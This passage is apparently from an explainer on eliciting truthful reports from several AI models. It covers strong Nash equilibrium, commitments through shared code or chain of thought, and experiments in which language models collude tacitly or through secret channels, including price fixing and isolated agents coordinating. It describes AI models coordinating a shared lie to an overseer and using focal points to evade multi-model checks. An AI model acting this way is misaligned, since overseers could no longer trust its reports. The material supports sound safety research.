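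In a **strong Nash equilibrium**, no group of agents of any size can make all its members better off by changing their messages together. An overseer who expects agents to deviate together would want a mechanism that fully implements the target rule in strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one such equilibrium exists and all of them give the right decision.

This is much harder to achieve. Maskin monotonicity is still necessary, by the earlier argument applied to groups. In every state, the mechanism must also have no possible outcome that all the models prefer to the target, because together they can bring about any outcome it can produce. The vault rule fails this second requirement with three case A models. After a theft, the target is "reject", which is worth 0 to each of them, while "keep" is worth 1. The mechanism must be able to produce "keep" for when the diamond is safe,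 so after a theft the models can agree to produce it.

The overseer can still succeed in case A by rewarding all three models. It lets them vote between "keep" and "reject, plus 2 for each model", and allows no other outcome. Each model faces the same choice that the overseer could have offered to just one, so they all vote for the right decision, and using three models only triples the total reward.

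No such menu exists in case B, because a payment large enough to make the models reject the plan after a theft would also make them reject a good one. The staged mechanism could handle case B only by setting one model against the other, which doesn't work if they act as a group.

Using models with different interests protects the overseer from shared lies better than using more models does. Every member of a group must gain from the lie, so a model that loses whenever the overseer keeps the plan would not join a lie that saves the plan, unless the other models could compensate it for the loss.

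Strong Nash equilibrium may be too pessimistic about models from rival developers. It assumes that a group can carry out any joint plan, even one that a member would gain by breaking. In the table above, model 2 could agree not to challenge the lie and then gain 10 by challenging it anyway, so the agreement holds only if model 2 can commit to it.

### Commitment and independence

People often find it hard to prove that they will keep a promise. AISI points out that an AI agent may be able to make its commitments more credible by sharing some of its code or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In case B, model 1 could commit this way to picking "reject" after any challenge, which would bring back the false "safe" that subgame perfection had ruled out.

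AISI therefore suggests that subgame perfection may be too narrow when AI agents can credibly signal commitments, and asks which solution concepts are right. The choice matters to the overseer because a mechanism proved correct under one concept can fail completely under another. AISI refers researchers to open-source game theory, which studies agents that can read some of each other's source code. It would help to know how much models should be able to see of one another, since this could support either useful cooperation or collusion.

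AISI also asks what "independent" has to mean in proposals that rely on independent AI models. The answer probably differs between mechanisms. Maskin's mechanism needs a model that can change its report without the others changing theirs, while peer prediction works best if the models have seen separate evidence. Two models from different developers might meet Maskin's condition and still have read the same sensor logs, or have learned the same habits from similar training data.

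### Experiments on collusion without communication

Several recent experiments suggest that language models coordinate well without exchanging messages. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions with several equally good answers, where the aim is to choose the answer others choose. People solve such problems with focal points, options that stand out for some reason other than their payoff. The models often matched or outperformed human participants, though people did clearly better on one of the two main question sets when trying to coordinate.

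Models from the same family coordinated substantially better, because their answers were less varied. More reasoning didn't help and sometimes made coordination worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often wrote long justifications and then fell back on a rule such as choosing the first option, even though the options were in random order. An overseer could weaken positional cues by giving each model the options in a different order.

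The most worrying result for the overseer is that different models coordinated at or above the human level after Aharon and colleagues, trying to improve their coordination, asked them to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans. A shared picture of what people think can therefore serve as a focal point for models that otherwise differ. Human simulators would use the same kind of picture, although these experiments involved harmless questions and no facts that the models had reason to hide.

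*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) studies coordination between isolated instances of a model that have never interacted. It argues that if they converge, it is probably because training gave them the same tendencies.

Pricing experiments are a harder test, because each seller can gain immediately by departing from the joint plan. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four language models run competing firms for 200 rounds. The models could see past prices but couldn't communicate, and they were told to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged 2.05 would raise its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34.

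When all four firms ran on the same model, the result depended heavily on which model it was:

| Model running all four firms | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | none |

The GPT firms weren't competing hard. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, which cost them customers.

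Mixing models from different companies did not reduce collusion on average. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of their component models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one firm for each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. An overseer who uses models from several developers as a safeguard would have to test the particular combination. Lee also describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and others, in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

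These were the cheapest models from each provider, with reasoning at its lowest setting, so the percentages may not carry over to stronger models. Unlike the reporters in the vault case, who might never see each other's answers, the firms saw one another's past prices and could respond to a price cut, which helps keep prices high. But a firm gains at once by undercutting its rivals, whereas a model rewarded for agreement gains nothing by departing from a shared lie, so the lie should be easier to sustain than a high price.

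Private communication adds to the problem. *Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents with harmless instructions a secret channel and compared the results with a setting where all the agents talked in public. About 58% of the models then gained some advantage for the pair, but a judge's scores pointed to collusion in only about 11%. The first figure is weak evidence, since a channel with no effect would produce a small positive difference in about half the models by chance. When the agents were prompted to collude, both figures rose to about 79%. Separating models is also difficult in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another.

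### Facts that the messages cannot express

Even truthful models might have no way to express what they know. A predictor need not contain anything that corresponds to "safe" or "stolen", the words the models and the overseer have used so far to describe the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an **ontology mismatch**, a difference between the concepts a model and a human use to represent the world.

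Some mismatches between a predictor's concepts and human ones are easy to resolve. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, a translator can find the diamond's position and check whether a human would call it "inside the vault". Christiano and colleagues worry most about predictors whose internal workings are too messy to match anything a human would recognise as a concept. Giving people the predictor's model of the world might not help, because the best model for predicting the footage may not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". Friedl and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming shared variables, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the model's representation of the world.

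No mechanism can elicit a fact that its messages cannot express. The outcome depends only on the messages, so if the models send the same messages in two states, the overseer makes the same decision in both. Longer messages help only if the overseer's rule can distinguish their meanings. The overseer must also write down the target rule in advance, which it can do only for states it can describe. If a plan replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy, neither "safe" nor "stolen" is clearly true until the overseer decides what it wanted to protect. Christiano and colleagues leave out such borderline cases and ask for correct answers only where the question is clear.

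A model can also send a message by choosing between outcomes, and it doesn't need a word for the fact to do so. If a model in case A accepts "reject, plus 2", it reports that the plan is worth less than 2 to it, even if it has no concept of theft. This could protect the overseer from dangers that nobody has named, provided those dangers also make the plan less valuable to the model. But the model would make the same choice if anything else lowered the plan's value below 2, so the overseer could not tell from that choice whether the diamond was gone.
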